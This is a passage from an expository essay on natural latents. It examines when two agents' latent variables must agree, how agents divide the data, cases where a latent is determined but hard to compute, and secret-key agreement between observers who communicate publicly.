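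The 2024 post offers a repair that doesn't require anyone to spot the hidden hypotheses. Each agent redraws every observable from its distribution given the others, and uses the redrawn values as the latent. For Alice the redrawn strings are almost always copies of the real ones, and for Bob they are almost always noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the data, but the agents nearly agree on what each value would imply about the data. If Bob saw two identical redrawn strings, which he considers almost impossible, he would conclude, as Alice would, that both real strings match them.

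Given a value of the latent, the two agents' conclusions about the data differ by about 100 bits of relative entropy on average. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction. For two observables, the bound is three times the relative entropy between the agents' distributions, and it grows with the number of observables, so they called the bound mediocre.

The agents also do not need to share a distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest computer programs that print the data. A latent is then a string. It mediates if the string, plus a private string for each observable, is nearly the shortest description of all the data. It is redundant if, for each observable, the string plus one private string is nearly the shortest description of that observable. If two latents each meet both conditions, a short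 program turns either into the other.

In this version, only the strings that occurred matter. If they match, they share a million bits, whatever anyone expected. According to a reply under *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a difference between the agents' prior beliefs adds its size in bits to the errors, which would be about 50 bits for Alice and Bob. However, no procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data.

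Agents usually also learn from different data. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* objected that if one agent sees spreadsheets A and AB, and the other sees B and AB, the second may have no latent for what only A reveals. The reply conceded that the model is oversimplified in this respect. The argument doesn't require identical data, but it does require the agents' predictions to match, which is less likely when their data differ.

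### Dividing the data the same way

Even when the agents' probabilities are identical, what they must share depends on how they divide the data. Case A has four recorded bits. X1 consists of V and U1, and X2 consists of U2 and a second copy of V, so the common part is V. If one observable instead contains both copies of V and the other contains U1 and U2, the two observables are independent. Their common part is then a constant, and a constant is an exact mediator. An agent who divides the data this way can have the right probabilities for all four bits and a latent with no information about V.

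Changing the variables can also replace one shared bit with another. If the first observable is (V, U1) and the second is (U2, V XOR U1), they determine the same three independent bits as before, but their common part is now V XOR U1 instead of V. These two bits are independent, so if Alice uses the original division and Bob uses this one, each can have an exact natural latent that reveals nothing about the other's.

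V is vulnerable because the data contain only two copies of it. If there were 100 copies, and each recorded bit were assigned to one of two observables at random with equal probability, both observables would contain V except with probability 2^−99. Similarly, almost any way of splitting 2,000 coin flips into two halves gives two good estimates of the coin's bias. So a quantity that leaves evidence in many places is common to both observables under most divisions, and the agents need to agree only roughly on how to divide the data.

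Agents still have to settle on which things to compare. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The theorem explains how the customer and bartender can mean the same kind of drink, but it assumes that both have already divided the room into individual drinks. The essay calls this assumption its "most egregious simplification".

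Different divisions also pick out different concepts. The features that cats share are a natural latent over the world's cats, while one cat's genome is a natural latent over that cat's cells. A reader of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* worried that agents would end up with a vast number of such latents, most of them unimportant. The reply was that a latent spread over more of space and time is more likely to matter to any given agent, unless the agent has particular reasons to care about something local, such as a cat it often meets. This rule of thumb gives agents some reason to make similar divisions, but it is not a theorem.

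### Explaining all the dependence

Alice can check that her own latent is a mediator, but she has to assume that Bob's is too. If his latent leaves some dependence unexplained, the result applies to him only approximately. In case A, if his latent leaves 0.1 bits of dependence unexplained, it leaves at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about V.

The bound is weaker in practice when the observables share a lot of information, because it counts bits in absolute terms. Suppose two photographs of a scene share a million bits, and Bob's latent accounts for 99.9% of them, leaving out 1,000. Alice's latent for the identity of the person in the picture might have only 30 bits. Even if each photograph determines it completely, Bob's latent could omit it, because 30 bits fit within the missing 1,000. A model can therefore score very well overall and still lack a small but important concept.

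Alice's own errors also weaken the guarantee. For instance, no latent for a closely correlated Gaussian pair can have all three errors much below 0.2 bits.

The third premise may also be too permissive, because it allows Bob to use X1 itself as his latent. Wentworth and Lorell rely on this freedom when they prove that only natural latents have a guarantee. But "the first toss came up heads" hardly explains why two tosses tend to match, and an agent with limited memory would not use a whole photograph as its latent for predicting another.

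Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their result covers a "specific broad class" of rival latents and that further constraints could change it. Narrowing the class can only strengthen what the result guarantees. For instance, if both agents had to use a least complex mediator, they would have to agree on the coin in the box example, but not on a latent for the noisy typewriter. Nobody has worked out which restrictions realistic agents satisfy.

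Wentworth and Lorell also give an informal reason why agents might choose natural latents without being forced to. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel has an incentive to pass on only the smallest mediator. A system that has to work when some of its inputs are missing has an incentive to track what is redundant. A natural latent is both the smallest mediator and the largest redund, so both incentives favor it. The argument describes tendencies, and it applies only where a good natural latent exists.

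### Latents in two separate models

The claim that Bob's latent determines Alice's requires a joint distribution that includes both, but each agent's model includes only one. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell point out that a latent amounts to a rule that gives its distribution for each outcome of the data. Bob can therefore add Alice's latent to his own model by adopting her rule, but the rule doesn't specify how the two latents are related given the data.

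Bob's model gives a joint distribution over the data and his own latent, so it also covers Alice's latent if hers is a function of the data. Exact redunds are functions of X1, so they don't need the fourth premise. An approximate redund in the deterministic sense nearly avoids the premise, because its entropy given the data is at most ε bits.

Noisy latents do need it. Suppose that in case B both agents use Wyner's fair bit, which is a fresh coin toss whenever X1 and X2 differ. If Alice's bit and Bob's are always equal, each determines the other. If the bits are independent given the data, they differ one time in 18, and each leaves 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the other. If they differ as often as the two models allow, which is 10.6% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.49 bits. All three arrangements fit both models and the same data, so observing X1 and X2 cannot distinguish them.

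The theorem for stochastic latents therefore assumes that the two are independent given the data. Agents who share random digits can make their samples match more often than independent sampling would. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe, 2019), a survey of how separated parties can turn one kind of shared randomness into another, describes a technique for this called correlated sampling. Two parties each know only their own distribution and want to draw values that match as often as possible. The lowest possible probability of a mismatch is the total variation distance between the distributions, and correlated sampling keeps the probability to at most twice that.

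### Determined but hard to compute

Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, nobody may be able to work out hers from his in practice. Suppose the shared item in case A is a number N instead of a bit, where N is the product of two random thousand-digit primes. Bob's latent is N, and Alice's is the pair of primes. Both are exact natural latents, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Getting Bob's latent from Alice's takes one multiplication, but getting hers from his requires factoring N, and nobody has published a method that would do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

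The definition of a redund has the same gap. Each observable contains N and so determines the primes, but an observer who looks at N can't find them. The version with shortest programs has this gap too, because a program that tries every possible divisor is very short, however long it takes to run. To use the guarantee in practice, Alice and Bob would need a latent that is easy to compute from each observable, and a translation that is easy to compute from Bob's latent. Neither the exact argument nor the bound δ + 2ε provides these.

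### Observers who can talk

Gács–Körner common information also assumes that the two observers don't communicate. An example in Romashchenko and Zimand's *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (2017) shows how much this matters.

The example uses a finite field with 2^n elements, a set of 2^n numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided without leaving the set. Alice knows a random line y = ax + b, and Bob knows a random point (c, d) on it. With n = 100, each has 200 bits and together they have 300, so the mutual information is 100 bits. But a chain of lines and points connects any line to any other, so C_GK is zero. The maximal correlation is only 2^−50, so by Witsenhausen's bound, if Alice and Bob each compute a fair bit without communicating, their bits match barely more often than two independent coin tosses.

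Now Alice publicly announces the slope a. Bob computes b = d − ac, so both know the whole line. They have agreed on 200 bits after a 100-bit message. An eavesdropper who heard a has learned nothing about b, so b can serve as a 100-bit secret key. If we count the message as part of both observables, the line is an exact natural latent.

The variable Alice and Bob agree on depends on what they tell each other. If Bob announces c instead, Alice computes d = ac + b, and d is the secret key. Together, the line and the point determine both b and d, but neither Alice nor Bob had to know both beforehand. Communication thus expands what two agents can come to share, which is distinct from what they must already have in common.

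Sudan and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which the parties agree on more bits than they send and the surplus becomes a secret key. For a thousand pairs of the noisy copy in case B, Alice can send about 469 checks, plus a small safety margin, each the parity of a random selection of her bits. Bob searches for the one plausible record that passes all the checks. They then share 1,000 bits, and about 531 further parities give a key that the eavesdropper can't predict. Without talking, they couldn't agree on one fair bit with an error rate below 10%.

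In 1993, Ueli Maurer, and separately Rudolf Ahlswede and Imre Csiszár, showed that the highest key rate for independent pairs equals the mutual information. The upper limit follows from ideas already used for natural latents. Each party can compute the key given the transcript, so the key is a redund, and its entropy is at most the mutual information that remains given the transcript. Conditioning can increase mutual information, as in case E, but conditioning on the transcript can't, because each message depends only on one party's data and the earlier messages.

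Romashchenko and Zimand proved a version for individual strings, with the lengths of shortest programs in place of entropies. Alice and Bob can agree on a secret key whose length equals the mutual information of their strings, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the strings' length, and no protocol can produce a longer key. Both need to know in advance the complexity of each string and of the pair. The protocols are generally slow, which Romashchenko and Zimand expected because the protocols work for any kind of correlation between the strings.

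The protocol sends about as many bits as it takes to describe Alice's string given Bob's, or Bob's given Alice's, whichever is fewer. If Alice and Bob use public random digits and always send fewer bits than this by a fixed fraction, then for some pairs of strings the key shrinks to a negligible share of the mutual information.

Three parties can produce a secret by talking publicly, even where no single number measures what they share. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each know one of three random points on a line. Each point contains 2n bits, and the three together contain 5n. For everyone to learn all three points, they must broadcast at least 4.5n bits in total, which they can do by sending 1.5n each. The longest secret key they can agree on is the difference between 5n and 4.5n, or 0.5n bits.
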